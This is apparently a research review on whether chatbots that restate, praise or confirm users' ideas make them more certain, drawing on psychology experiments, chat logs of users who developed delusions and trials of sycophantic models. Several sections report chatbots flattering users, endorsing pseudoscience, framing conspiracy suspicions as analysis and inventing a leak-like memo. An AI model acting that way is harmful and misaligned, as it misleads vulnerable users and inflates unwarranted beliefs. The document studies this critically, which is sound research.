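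Half the students answered the first questionnaire by choosing between two words, such as "good" and "bad". The more often they had done this for an issue, the more extreme their final ratings of it were (p = .02). The other half used nine-point scales in the first questionnaire and showed no such trend. The difference in trend between the two halves was not quite significant (p = .08). Downing and colleagues think the students who used the scales remembered roughly how extreme their earlier answers had been and stayed close to them.

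Offering only two options may also have created opinions, since students with no view had to pick a side and may have stuck to it. In a second study, 61 students therefore said aloud how they felt about each issue in their own words, and knew they could say they had no strong feelings. Extremity averaged 7.98 for issues they had not yet discussed, 7.78 after one statement, 8.20 after three and 9.08 after five.

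The spoken answers also became slightly more extreme and less elaborate with repetition, though neither trend was quite significant. Downing and colleagues suggest that people drop their qualifications as they repeat themselves, and that the simpler version then shapes their rating. A user who starts with "small teams make better software when the product is new" may leave out the condition by the fifth message, and the model then has only the blunter claim to continue from.

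Some of the increase may come from how people use rating scales. In a third study by Downing and colleagues, 55 students repeatedly described the colours of Chinese characters shown in shades from red through purple to blue. Later, the students saw the characters in black and rated the colours they remembered on a nine-point scale. They gave more extreme ratings to characters they had seen and described more often. Norris (2011), in *Real or Artifact?*, used a similar task and found that ratings became more extreme on a numbered scale but not on a scale of colour shades. Repetition also made people more confident, and they may have expressed that confidence by choosing numbers closer to the ends of the scale. Norris found evidence both for this explanation and for a real change in judgment.

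This is a problem for measures of attitude, because someone can become surer that they mildly favour a policy without favouring it more. It is less of a problem for ratings of truth, because being surer of a claim is much the same as thinking it more likely to be true.

### Groups that take up each other's arguments

Like-minded people usually hold more extreme views after a discussion than before, which psychologists call group polarization. The usual explanations are that they hear new arguments for their side or discover how many others share their view. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995), in *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions*, suspected that people also become more extreme by hearing themselves state their views.

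Their first study had 35 groups of four students. The experimenters used a questionnaire to find five political issues on which all four leaned the same way. They added a sixth on which the students disagreed, because students in a pilot who agreed about everything had not taken the task very seriously. In ordinary conversation, people hear most about the topics they talk about most. To separate the effects of speaking and hearing, the experimenters had each student meet one-on-one with other group members 15 times, for one minute each, on a fixed schedule. In each meeting, each student spoke for 30 seconds about an assigned issue while the other listened without replying. Students spoke about a given issue up to six times and heard about it up to five times, and the two counts were almost uncorrelated (.06).

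After adjustment for the students' initial views, final ratings were more extreme for the discussed issues (5.81 points) than for the others (4.84 points). Each time a student stated a view, its extremity rose by 0.09 points, so six statements added about half a point. Hearing someone else's view one more time had no significant effect.

The effect of speaking varied widely between groups. To find out why, Brauer and colleagues transcribed part of the discussion in 16 groups, chosen because they had the largest or smallest effects. They counted how often members used an argument that another member had already made. The effect of speaking was larger in groups that did this more (a correlation of .62). The correlation was still .54 after controlling for ratings of argument quality. This control was needed because better arguments might be both more persuasive and more likely to be taken up.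 The correlation between the effect of speaking and how often members repeated their own arguments was weaker and not significant (.35).

An argument counted as taken up if another member expressed the same idea in any words. Counting only identical or very similar wording gave comparable but generally weaker results, so the pattern did not depend on members repeating each other's exact words. Choosing groups from the two extremes makes a correlation look larger than it would across all 35 groups, and Brauer and colleagues had not predicted this result.

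Brauer and colleagues tested this in a second study, with 46 groups of three who talked freely for 16 minutes. They told two members of each group to bring up particular issues often. In half the groups, they told the third member to use the others' arguments, either repeating or rephrasing them. In the other half, they told all three members to avoid repeating one another. They excluded two groups that disagreed too much. The table shows how many points of extremity each additional statement or speaker added.

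| What increased by one | Study 1 (35 groups) | Study 2, all groups (44) | Study 2, used others' arguments (22) | Study 2, avoided them (22) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times the person stated their own view | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.14 (not significant) |
| Times the person heard someone else's view | 0.05 (not significant) | -0.05 (not significant) | -0.08 (not significant) | -0.02 (not significant) |
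| Number of people the person heard from | 0.21 (p = .051) | – | – | – |

Speaking about an issue more often made people's views more extreme, and this effect was about three times as large in groups where the third member took up the others' arguments. In those groups, a person who spoke about an issue four times instead of once would end up about 1.3 points more extreme, compared with 0.4 points in the other groups.

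The evidence for this difference is weaker than its size suggests. The difference was only marginally significant across all 44 groups (p < .10). It became significant when Brauer and colleagues left out one group whose members said at least 30 times that they knew nothing about an issue. They had good reasons to leave it out, but a rank-based test that kept the group and reduced its influence gave p = .056. The students also partly determined how many statements they made, and they may have talked more about issues on which their views were already hardening.

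The instructions influenced the discussion less than Brauer and colleagues had hoped. In the ten groups they checked, members took up an average of 11 arguments when one of them was trying to, and 6 when all of them were trying not to. Comparing frequent repetition with none might have shown a larger difference.

The instructions also did not reliably change how far groups polarized overall. Across both conditions, average extremity rose from 8.36 before the discussion to 8.85 afterwards. Having others take up one's arguments may therefore have strengthened the link between talking about an issue and becoming more extreme on it, without making the whole group much more extreme. But the study had so few groups that it could easily have missed a moderate difference in overall polarization.

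### How far the comparison with a model goes

A chat user who argues for small teams, reads the model's version and then argues again is doing roughly what these students did. A user of a curated loop may write very little after the opening, so their case is similar only if choosing a continuation counts as expressing a view. It might, since students who only chose between "good" and "bad" also became more extreme. But those students were giving a verdict, whereas a user may keep a passage because it is well written.

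The students' partners were also real people who had leaned the same way before they met. Their agreement was some evidence that other students shared the view, whereas a model's restatement comes from the user's own text. In the first study, the number of people a student heard from seemed to matter more than the number of statements, although Brauer and colleagues did not test this directly. Pillai and Fazio found no such advantage for several sources in their headline experiments. If the number of people does matter when they openly agree, one model that restates a claim thirty times should have less effect than several colleagues who each say it once. This assumes that the user doesn't count each continuation as another source.

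In the second study, the students also combined repetition with approval. The instructions for taking up arguments suggested phrases such as "I agree with Andy", while the other instructions ruled out even "Good point!", so we can't tell how much of the difference came from hearing one's argument again and how much from hearing that it was good.

Brauer and colleagues offer three explanations, which have different implications for a language model:

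- Hearing an argument from somebody else may make it more vivid and easier to remember. A restatement by a model could do the same, even if the user knows that the model has no opinion.
- People may feel responsible for an argument once they have convinced someone with it, and become more committed to it. This should matter less with a model, unless the user thinks they have changed its mind.
- People may conclude that an argument must be good if somebody else wants to use it. An assistant that praises the user would encourage this more than a base model that continues an essay, since a base model will also continue a bad one.

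Brauer and colleagues find the last explanation most plausible. If they are right, a user could weaken the effect by reminding themselves that the model would have developed the opposite argument just as readily.

The experiments also don't show that people rate a view as truer when they come to hold it more strongly. A student could support lower military spending more strongly without changing any factual belief about the military. There is some reason to expect truth ratings to rise too, because Ozubko and Fugelsang (2010), in *Remembering Makes Evidence Compelling*, found that retrieving a claim from memory can make it seem truer. A user who restates their idea in every message also retrieves it each time, so some of the increase in rated truth could come from the user's own restating, whatever the model replies.

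Both papers by this research group are about thirty years old, and their participants were students at one university. Norris's colour experiments tested a related effect, but no one seems to have replicated the group discussions recently, even though the finding about other people's repetition depends on them.

### Doubtful speakers and receptive listeners

Arguing for one's own view can also make it less extreme. *Meta-Cognition Predicts Attitude Depolarization and Intentions to Engage With the Opposition* reports two studies, with 276 and 495 participants, in which people argued for opinions they already held. In the first, those with little confidence in their attempt were more likely to move towards the middle. The paper also reports that the link between confidence and polarization was the same regardless of the audience's attitudes.

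Trying to write an argument can therefore show people how weak their case is. If a model polishes a user's clumsy paragraph about small teams, the user may feel that they have argued well and keep a view they would otherwise have softened. This is speculation, because the studies did not involve a model, and a model that asked for evidence could have the opposite effect.

In another line of research, a listener's reaction does seem to matter. Higgins and Rholes introduced the "saying is believing" effect in 1978. Participants read an ambiguous description of a person and then described him to someone who supposedly liked or disliked him. They slanted their descriptions to suit the listener, and later their own memories and impressions of the person were slanted in the same way.

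Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll reported in 2005 that speakers' memories shifted when they learned that the listener had correctly identified the person from their description, but not when the listener had failed. The shift also occurred with listeners from the speaker's own group but not with outsiders, and the speaker's trust in the listener's judgment helped explain this difference.

In the saying-is-believing experiments, speakers adapted their message to the listener, whereas a model usually adapts to the user. The effect of a listener's acceptance could still carry over to conversations with a model. An assistant that seems to understand everything gives the user the success in communicating that Echterhoff and colleagues' speakers needed, but it may have little effect on a user who doesn't trust its judgment. This is consistent with the finding that audience attitudes made no difference,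 because that finding concerned the link between confidence and extremity. The saying-is-believing experiments measured memory, and they concerned the audience's response as well as its attitude.

### The feeling of having known it already

Repetition can also make people misremember when they learned something. *Illusions of knowledge due to mere repetition* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2024) reports four experiments in which people read trivia and then said whether they had known each statement before the study. *Does repeated information trick us into thinking we knew it all along?* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2024) describes the first experiment, in which 194 people read 25 true statements, such as "A koala's pouch opens rearward", and then judged those and 25 new ones. They were more likely to say they had already known the repeated statements than the new ones.

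The second experiment used false statements and asked 191 people whether they had already known that each one was false. Repetition slightly increased how often they said yes here too. People seem to have mistaken recent familiarity for older knowledge, even knowledge that a statement was false. This distinguishes the illusion from a simple tendency to accept whatever is familiar.

In the third experiment, 197 people who claimed to have known a statement also had to say where they had learned it. They could choose a source such as a book, television or another person, or admit that they had not known it. Very few took back their claim. The fourth experiment, with 191 people and false statements, produced similar results. Asking people where they learned something therefore doesn't reliably expose the mistake, because they can name a plausible source.

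The user in the invented session held the view about small teams before it began, so the illusion is more likely to affect what the model adds. If the model makes up a survey and mentions it several times, the user may later feel they heard of it years ago. The survey would then look like old, independent evidence for their view.

### Forgetting whose idea it was

Source memory, the memory of where an idea came from, can fail in two ways after a session with a model. Users may remember the model's idea as their own, and so overestimate what they knew or worked out themselves. They may also attribute their own idea to the model and count it as outside support. The headline experiments could not detect this second error.

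Psychologists use the term inadvertent plagiarism for when people claim others' ideas and sincerely believe the ideas are theirs. In experiments by Stark, Perfect and Newstead, published in 2005, people in groups suggested unusual uses for everyday objects, then either imagined some of the ideas or thought of ways to improve them. A week later, people claimed more of the other members' ideas as their own if they had thought of improvements, but not if they had only imagined the ideas. Working on an idea seems to leave memories that resemble those of inventing it, and a user who edits and extends a model's suggestion does the same kind of work.

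Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Memory Gap*, measured both mistakes with an AI chatbot. They gave 184 people eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic pollution in the oceans, and asked for five short ideas about each. Participants came up with half the ideas themselves and copied the other half from the chatbot. They then expanded each idea into a sentence, using the chatbot for half of them, so that every combination of idea source and sentence source occurred.

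About a week later, participants saw the 40 sentences again, mixed with 20 new ones. If they remembered working on a sentence, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI support, and then answered the same question about the wording. They also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The table gives estimates from the researchers' statistical models.

| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence | Confidence about the idea |
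|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 91.5% | 85.2 |
| AI | Participant | 37.7% | 79.0% | 80.0 |
| Participant | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% | 80.3 |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% | 78.9 |

When participants had expanded the AI's idea, they mistook it for their own about 60% of the time. This fits the older finding about improving other people's ideas. It may also explain how a user could become proud of an argument the model suggested.

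The third row is the closest to a restatement, since the participant had the idea and the AI put it into words. Participants correctly identified the source of these ideas 64% of the time, compared with 92% when they had written the sentence themselves. They therefore credited the AI with roughly a third of their own ideas after it expressed them once.

Participants may have worked out the source of an idea from the style of the sentence instead of remembering it. When Zindulka and colleagues asked participants about their strategies, 58% mentioned cues such as tone, grammar or length. Relying on style would explain why people did better when the idea and the sentence had the same source. If so, users who remember their own idea but forget who thought of it could attribute it to the model because the model's prose is fluent.

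A user would probably recognise a long-held opinion more easily than these ideas, which were typically three words long and answered somebody else's questions, so the experiment is a better guide to the smaller arguments a user thinks up during a session. The user may remember starting with the claim about small teams but forget that they, not the model, first said that large teams spend too much time in meetings. When they reread the model's version, they could mistake it for an independent reason.

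Participants also wrongly remembered working on about 39% of the new sentences about familiar problems, even though each one contained a distinctive name. They made this mistake about text they had never seen, so a user who reads five continuations at every step will probably lose track of which ones they kept.

For ideas that were their own but worded by the AI, participants were no more confident when they identified the source correctly than when they got it wrong (the correlation between confidence and accuracy was almost exactly zero). A saved record would be more reliable than confidence, provided it showed where the user first mentioned each idea as well as who wrote the final text.

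To mistake their own idea for outside agreement, users must credit the model with the idea and also treat the model's supposed contribution as a reason to believe it. Zindulka and colleagues measured the misattribution but did not ask participants how true or how widely shared they thought their ideas were. Their "AI support" option also included ideas that participants had developed with the chatbot's help, not just those that came entirely from it, so some participants who chose it may still have felt that the idea was partly theirs.

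## What chat logs and user reports show about restatement

Chat logs show how often models restate what users tell them, whereas in laboratory studies the experimenters set the number of repetitions. The most detailed logs come from people who reported psychological harm, and their chatbots usually combined restatement with praise and new claims. The logs are therefore better evidence of what users read than of how repetition affected their beliefs.

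### Logs from 19 users who reported harm

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. Many of the users came from a support group, and some had appeared in news stories. About half of the logs contained pseudoscientific theories, such as a method for travelling faster than light, and about half contained discussions of whether the AI was conscious. Where the model was recorded, it was GPT-4o in 81% of cases and GPT-5 in about 12%.

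After reading the logs, the researchers wrote 28 codes, each describing something a user or chatbot might do in a message. There were too many messages to label by hand, so they had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, score each message from 0 to 10 on how well a code fitted it. The model also saw the three preceding messages. Most codes applied to a message if the score was at least 7, but some required at least 9.

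To check the labels, three people rated each of 560 messages without seeing the model's answers. The model's labels matched the majority's 77.9% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.566. The raters' agreement with one another was similar, at 0.613 on a related measure. However, the model applied codes too readily. Among the 280 messages drawn at random, it applied a code 49 times, while the majority of raters did so 25 times.

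### How often the chatbots restated the user

Chatbots showed some form of sycophancy in more than 70% of their messages (the figure in the paper's introduction is more than 80%). The code closest to restatement is the "reflective summary", in which the chatbot restates the user's messages to show that it has understood them. Summaries that the user asked for or that add substantial new content don't count. In one example, a user describes a magnetic energy system, and the chatbot replies that the user has essentially outlined a way to store magnetic energy in a stable plasma arc.

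Two other sycophantic codes have higher rates in Moore and colleagues' table, although they call this one the most common. The rates below are averages across participants, and the last column comes from the check by human raters.

| Code | Chatbot messages with this code | Model's labels that most raters confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Positive affirmation (endorses or praises the user's ideas, efforts or feelings) | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
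| Grand significance (says that the user or their ideas have historic or cosmic importance) | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Reflective summary | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |

If only a third of the reflective summaries were genuine, the true rate would be about 12%. Nine messages are too few to correct the rate precisely, since the 95% interval for the confirmed share runs from about 7% to 70%, which would put the true rate between 3% and 25%. The model may also have missed some summaries, although the raters found none among the 11 messages it left unlabelled. The raters could be wrong too. They unanimously rejected one message that Moore and colleagues thought the model might have labelled correctly. The evidence that these chatbots often praised their users is much stronger than the evidence on how often they restated what users said.

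The code also differs from restatement in this report's sense. It includes summaries of events and requests, which may contain no claim that anyone could come to believe more strongly. It excludes cases where the chatbot repeats its own earlier words, even if those words originally restated the user's claim. Gemini also received too little of the conversation to identify a claim from an hour earlier.

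Six of the twelve replies in the invented chat were restatements. At the rate in the logs, there would be about four, and at the corrected rate only one or two. The real conversations had a median of 14 messages, but the longest had 5,067 and could contain hundreds of restatements even at the lower rate. These would probably concern many different claims, and the published figures don't show how often any one claim was restated.

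### What came with the restatements

Moore and colleagues noticed that chatbots often rephrased a user's idea, extended it and told the user it was important. For example, one user wondered whether an AI's inability to feel stillness might prevent it from being sentient. The chatbot suggested exploring the idea further, saying it had huge potential for AI research and philosophy. A user who became more confident after such a reply might have been responding to the idea's familiarity, the approval or the suggestion that researchers would be interested.

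The logs can't separate the effect of repetition from other influences, such as users taking approval as a sign of truth or the kind of flattery in the formal model. Nobody varied these influences or asked users after each reply how strongly they believed a claim.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) came closer to studying changes in belief by tracking when users and chatbots endorsed a delusion. Users did so in 15.3% of their messages and chatbots in 28.6% of theirs. A statistical model in which users and chatbots influenced each other fitted the logs significantly better than one in which users influenced chatbots but not the reverse.

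This is some evidence that the chatbots did more than follow the user. But the analysis tracked what users wrote, and someone can write about a delusion more often without becoming surer of it. A change of topic could also have made both sides mention the delusion more. Even if the chatbots influenced users, the analysis doesn't show whether they did it by restating users' ideas or by adding their own.

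It is hard to generalise from any of these rates because the researchers excluded logs that showed no delusions, which left them no ordinary conversations for comparison. Moore and colleagues say that several of their codes can occur in harmless chats. A reflective summary is one example, since an assistant may restate a request to check that it has understood. We therefore can't tell from these logs whether restatement was unusually common among people who came to harm, let alone whether it contributed to the harm.

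### How users described the chatbot

For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who said they had experienced such a spiral. Participants often started with practical or creative work and moved on to emotional support, role-play or intensive collaboration. In many accounts, the participant developed a complex project or theory with the chatbot while it strongly validated their ideas. Some came to regard the chatbot as an "intellectual authority".

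If users see the chatbot as an authority, they may treat its restatement of their own theory as an expert's agreement. This could raise their belief more than repetition alone would, as credible sources did in the experiments by Nadarevic and colleagues. After working on a theory with the chatbot, users may also forget which ideas were their own.

Some participants publicised their work with AI or pursued patents, so they apparently took it seriously. But they were describing past experiences they had since come to see as harmful, and hindsight may have changed how they remembered the chatbot's role. Moore and colleagues also say that many of the interviewees were among the people whose logs they analysed, so the two samples overlap.

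### Tests of other models

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested other models on 589 excerpts from the logs of 18 users. Each model wrote new replies to the users' messages. It always saw the original conversation up to that point, so its new replies never became part of the conversation it saw later.

Sycophancy appeared in 62.2% of the original replies in these excerpts. The rate for the tested models ranged from 9.9% for Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, to 37.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.4, from the same company as GPT-4o, scored about 21%. At least some of the drop from 62.2% is due to selection rather than better models, because the researchers had chosen excerpts in which the original chatbot behaved badly. When they ran GPT-4o again, its rate was only 35.5%, although it had produced most of the original replies.

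In the invented session, the share of restatements seemed likely to rise as agreeing passages accumulated. *DelusionEval* tested something related by giving models more of the earlier conversation. An extra 100 messages raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points but had no detectable effect on sycophancy. This estimate controlled for how often the chatbot had already behaved the same way, so it doesn't show whether past agreement leads to more agreement. The replay method also can't show a model building on its own replies, as it would in a curated loop.

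For *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each with GPT-4o and GPT-5, using another model, Kimi K2, to play the user. They started the conversations from 14 prompts about subjects such as vaccine conspiracies and grandiose theories. They used each prompt with both models, through the ordinary chat interface and through the API, the connection programmers use.

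Two research assistants scored each reply for sycophancy, defined as overt praise. In the chat interface, GPT-5 scored lower than GPT-4o but still averaged nearly one point per turn. A single strong instance could score three points, so some replies may have contained no sycophancy, although Kirgis and colleagues describe the average as nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn. The assistants' scores agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.41 across all the behaviours they rated.

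A restatement can make a user's idea sound more credible without adding evidence. In one conversation about vaccine vials, GPT-4o told the simulated user that they were not imagining a conspiracy but mapping a "structural blind spot", which presented the suspicion as analysis. The chatbot then offered to draft a fictional whistleblower memo, and later said the memo looked like a real internal leak. A real user could read their own suspicion in the words of an invented insider, which might seem more like independent support than the chatbot's agreement would.

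The results also varied with how and when the researchers tested a model. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behaviour, which included reinforcing delusions as well as praise, through the API as in the chat interface. GPT-5's API responses changed from mostly negative behaviours in August 2025 to mostly positive ones in October. A rate measured for one version may therefore be a poor guide to what users of a model with the same name read two months later.

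### Counting restatements of a single claim

To compare a conversation with the laboratory experiments, researchers would need to count how often a particular claim recurs in it. *BAIT* (Fettach and De Bie, 2026), a study of news articles, provides a suitable rule. Its annotators marked a claim as a possible trigger of the illusory truth effect if an article stated it at least twice, in the same or different words. Returning to the same topic was not enough. The annotators then grouped all the statements of each claim together.

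The table applies this rule and the reflective-summary code to invented replies to a user who has written that small teams make better software than large ones.

| Invented reply | Repeats the claim under the news rule? | Reflective summary under the chat-log code? |
|---|---|---|
| "You're saying that small groups write better programs." | Yes | Yes |
| The same sentence, forty messages later | Yes | Probably not, because the annotator sees only three earlier messages |
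| "Large teams cannot make good software." | No, this is a stronger claim | No, it goes beyond what the user wrote |
| "Large teams hold too many meetings." | No, this is a different claim on the same topic | No, it adds something new |
| "You joined the company in May and left in August." (The user had just said so.) | No, this repeats something else | Yes |

A researcher studying belief should count restatements and record whether each came with praise, a reason or supposed evidence. "Exactly right, small teams make better software" would count as one restatement with praise. The researcher could then separate plain repetition from the combinations of repetition and support that were common in the chat logs. They could also check whether a user had seen an idea as many times as it took in the trivia experiments for further repetition to add little.

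Searching for identical words would miss many restatements. Fettach and De Bie compared their labels for 32 of the articles with older labels that marked repetition as a persuasion technique. They found repeated claims in 16 articles that lacked the older label, and they attribute the difference to their rule, which also counts reworded claims.

But applying the rule takes judgment. Two trained annotators agreed moderately on which articles contained a repeated claim (a kappa of 0.55), and their overlap on the exact words was 0.62, where 1 is a perfect match. Six recent language models did much worse at finding and grouping the repeated statements, averaging 0.30 on a stricter scale from 0 to 1 even with ten worked examples. A person would therefore still need to check any count for a long transcript. The annotators judged only what might influence a reader, and nobody measured whether readers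 believed the repeated claims more.

### Selection in chats and curated loops

None of these studies analysed a loop in which a user curates a base model's output. The Loom developer gave a first-hand account of the "Loom of Time", but they recognised the returning idea as their own, so their account can't show how often users fail to recognise theirs.

In a case similar to curating, one user in the chat logs asked the chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve the chatbot's personality, then pasted the message into new conversations and kept revising it. The chatbot eventually replied that the message had caused "emergent behavior" and that the user had built a "symbolic consciousness scaffolding", which looked like confirmation that the message worked.

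The logs could also contain evidence about which replies users select. ChatGPT saves a conversation as a branching tree, so the file keeps both versions when a user asks for another reply. Moore and colleagues analyzed only one branch, normally the one the user had ended on. Their figures therefore leave out any restatements that users read and then replaced, just as the finished document from a curated loop would. Comparing the replaced replies with the ones users continued from could show whether people prefer replies that restate their ideas. Researchers would first have to separate the replaced replies from branches created by editing an earlier message.

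## Experiments in which people talk or write with a language model

Chatbots that agree with people can make them surer of their opinions, and several randomised trials have tested this with live models. How well a trial applies to a model that keeps restating a user's own ideas depends on whether the claim was the participant's own, whether the model restated it and how often, and what the comparison was. None of the trials described here isolates the effect of restatement, but the one that comes closest suggests that new facts change people's views more than validation does.

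### Chatbots that take the user's side

In one of three experiments in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people talked with GPT-4o about a real conflict from their past. The researchers instructed the model to treat the person's actions as either "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or the opposite (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025 preprint). After eight rounds of chat, participants rated how right they had been on a scale from 1 to 7. The group with the agreeing model gave ratings 1.03 points higher than the other group (95% interval 0.81 to 1.26). Their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship was 0.49 points lower.

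The ratings came after the chat and there was no neutral model, so the gap could mean that agreement raised people's confidence, that criticism lowered it, or both. Cheng and colleagues explain that participants often took "neutral" replies as implicit approval. A reply that only repeats a user's claim might also seem like agreement.

In the other two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in somebody else's conflict and read a single reply. Agreement again made them feel more in the right, by 2.07 points in one experiment and 1.55 in the other. Neither a warm, human-sounding style nor telling participants that the reply came from a person instead of an AI made a significant difference to this judgment. The second result fits the finding that AI labels do little to weaken persuasive messages.

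Agreement had a larger effect on participants who saw the adviser as more objective. The researchers measured this perception rather than assigning it at random, so these participants may have differed in other ways too. Participants in the live chat described the agreeing model as "objective" or "fair" about as often as the disagreeing one. They seem to have accepted the agreeing model as an outside judge, even though it had instructions to take their side. A user makes the same mistake when they count a model's restatement of their idea as independent support.

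### Agreement with and without facts

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, with 3,285 participants in total, that add comparisons to help explain why agreement has an effect. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first, in which 1,083 people had a short chat with GPT-4o. One group's chatbot affirmed their views on gun control, another's questioned them, and a third's had no special instructions. A fourth group talked about owning dogs and cats. Everyone rated their attitude to gun control, and how certain they were of it, before and after the chat.

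*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the agreeing chatbot increased the extremity of people's attitudes by 2.68 percentage points and their certainty by 4.04. The disagreeing chatbot reduced extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group. GPT-4o without special instructions did not significantly increase extremity, so discussing the subject with a chatbot for a few minutes was apparently not enough to produce a clear change.

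The third experiment had 1,183 participants and used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. This time, some of the agreeing and disagreeing chatbots gave facts, while others only validated or challenged the person. When the chatbots gave facts, the agreeing ones left people with more extreme attitudes than the disagreeing ones did; without facts, there was no difference. Rathje and colleagues conclude that one-sided facts drove the changes in extremity and certainty, while validation drove people's enjoyment of the chat.

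The chatbots that agreed without giving facts come closest in these trials to a model that only restates, because they could offer little except praise and the user's own view in other words. If praise and restatement were enough to strengthen opinions considerably, people who talked to these chatbots should have ended up with more extreme attitudes than people whose chatbot challenged them.

But this comparison could easily miss an effect of repetition. A chatbot has to mention someone's support for gun control to question it, so both groups may have encountered the opinion about equally often. Any effect of repetition would then have been similar in both groups, so comparing them would not reveal it. Participants may also have already held firm views that repetition could do little to strengthen.

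A chat can also make people more certain when nobody has instructed the model to be agreeable. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compares ordinary versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 with versions prompted to be more sycophantic. On subjective tasks, chats with the ordinary versions raised certainty by 0.13 standard deviations and chats with the more sycophantic ones raised it by 0.20, a significant difference. The increase with the ordinary versions was about two thirds as large, though ordinary models also flatter their users to some extent.

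On tasks with a correct answer, the increases in certainty were 0.16 and 0.17, which did not differ significantly. People also made smaller errors after talking to the ordinary models, so they had some reason to be more certain. On subjective questions, there is no correct answer to show whether a rise in certainty is justified.

### New examples for a user's guess

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested claims that participants came up with during the experiment. They told 557 people that a hidden rule determined sets of three numbers, and showed them 2-4-6 as a first example. The rule was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be correct. Before the second and third rounds, GPT-5.1 gave them another set of numbers that followed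 the true rule.

Many people guess something narrower than the true rule, such as "increases by 2". A model instructed to confirm that guess might offer 8-10-12, while one instructed to contradict it might offer 2-8-14. The table shows how participants' confidence changed between the first and third rounds, and how many found the rule.

| Examples from the model | Average change in confidence | Found the rule |
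|---|---|---|
| Chosen to fit the guess | +9.5 | 8.4% |
| Left to the model | +5.4 | 5.9% |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | -20.6 | 14.1% |
| Random even numbers | -56.8 | 29.5% |

People became more confident when the model chose its own examples, almost as much as when it was instructed to confirm their guesses. But they found the rule only about a fifth as often as people who saw random examples.

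Batista and Griffiths explain this with Bayes' rule. Suppose a user gives a probability of 0.5 to each of two rules, "even numbers that go up by two" and "any even numbers". Under the first rule, every example goes up by two. Under the second, suppose one in five does. An example that goes up by two is five times as likely under the first rule, so it raises that rule's probability from 0.5 to 0.83. Three such examples raise it above 0.99. But if the user has named the first rule and the model picks examples to fit it, the examples will go up by two even if the second rule is true, so they aren't evidence for the first.

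Other users will name the second rule, and most of their examples will count against the first. Batista and Griffiths prove that if users name rules in proportion to their beliefs, the average probability of each rule stays the same after the model's reply (0.5 in this example). Individual users become more confident in different rules, but the group gets no closer to the truth.

Participants could change their guess between rounds, so the confidence figures compare confidence in the latest guess with confidence in the first, which may have been a different rule. Dropout also left the final rating missing for 16.1% of people who saw random examples, compared with 1.8% of those who saw confirming ones. Dropout can't explain the whole gap between +9.5 and -56.8, but the exact sizes of the changes in confidence are uncertain.

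The experiment is evidence about an explanation other than repetition for the curated loop. The model supplied new numbers each time, and people seem to have misjudged how it chose them, like the simulated users who trusted a flattering bot. An invented example of a successful small team could mislead a user in the same way.

### Arguments for and against conspiracy theories

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger changes in belief. In the three experiments, 2,724 participants each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI tool summarised what they had written, and they rated their confidence in the summary from 0 to 100. The analysis included only people whose ratings fell between 25 and 75. GPT-4o then argued for or against the theory in a chat where the participant could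 send up to ten messages.

The second experiment had 814 participants and used the standard version of GPT-4o. Belief in the theory rose by 11.9 points when the model argued for it and fell by 12.9 points when the model argued against it. The first experiment, which used a modified version of GPT-4o, found a similar rise of 13.7 points and fall of 12.1 points.

New arguments explain these changes better than repetition does. Across the three experiments, the model made an average of 40 factual claims per conversation. In the first, participants reported learning more new information from the model that argued for the theory (6.15 on a scale from 1 to 10) than from the one that argued against it (5.14). In the third, researchers told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Arguing for the theory then raised belief by just 4.8 points, even though the whole chat was still about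 the theory.

Part of that reduction occurred because the model failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. It sometimes began by supporting the theory and ended up arguing against it. But even when the model did argue for the theory, the effect was less than half as large as before. Changing which arguments the model could use had a large effect on belief, which would be hard to explain if belief depended mainly on how often people read the claim.

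Comparing the two sides gives a rough estimate of the effect of repetition, if we assume that reading about the theory again adds the same amount to belief whichever side the model takes, and that arguments for and against are equally strong. In the second experiment, belief changed by +11.9 points when the model argued for the theory (repetition plus arguments) and by -12.9 when it argued against it (repetition minus arguments). Under these assumptions, the arguments moved belief by 12.4 points in either direction, and repetition changed it by -0.5. The same calculation for the first experiment gives +0.8 for repetition.

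Both estimates are close to zero, but they depend on assumptions that may be wrong. If the arguments against the theories were stronger, as they were in the third experiment, they could have hidden a positive effect of repetition. The models may also have stated the theories a different number of times. Everyone read an AI summary of their own theory before the first rating, so the trial can't show whether seeing their idea in the model's words had already changed their belief.

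After the misleading conversations, the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them, then had a second chatbot rebut the first one's false claims. In the second experiment, belief fell by 14.6 points, to 3.2 points below where it had started, even though the correction must have mentioned the theory again.

This is encouraging for beliefs that rest on bad evidence, because a correction can remove that evidence. It is less clear how a correction would affect someone who believes a claim more strongly only because it has become familiar, since there may be no false statement to rebut. The final rating came right after the correction, so it doesn't show whether belief rose again later.

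### Writing with an opinionated assistant

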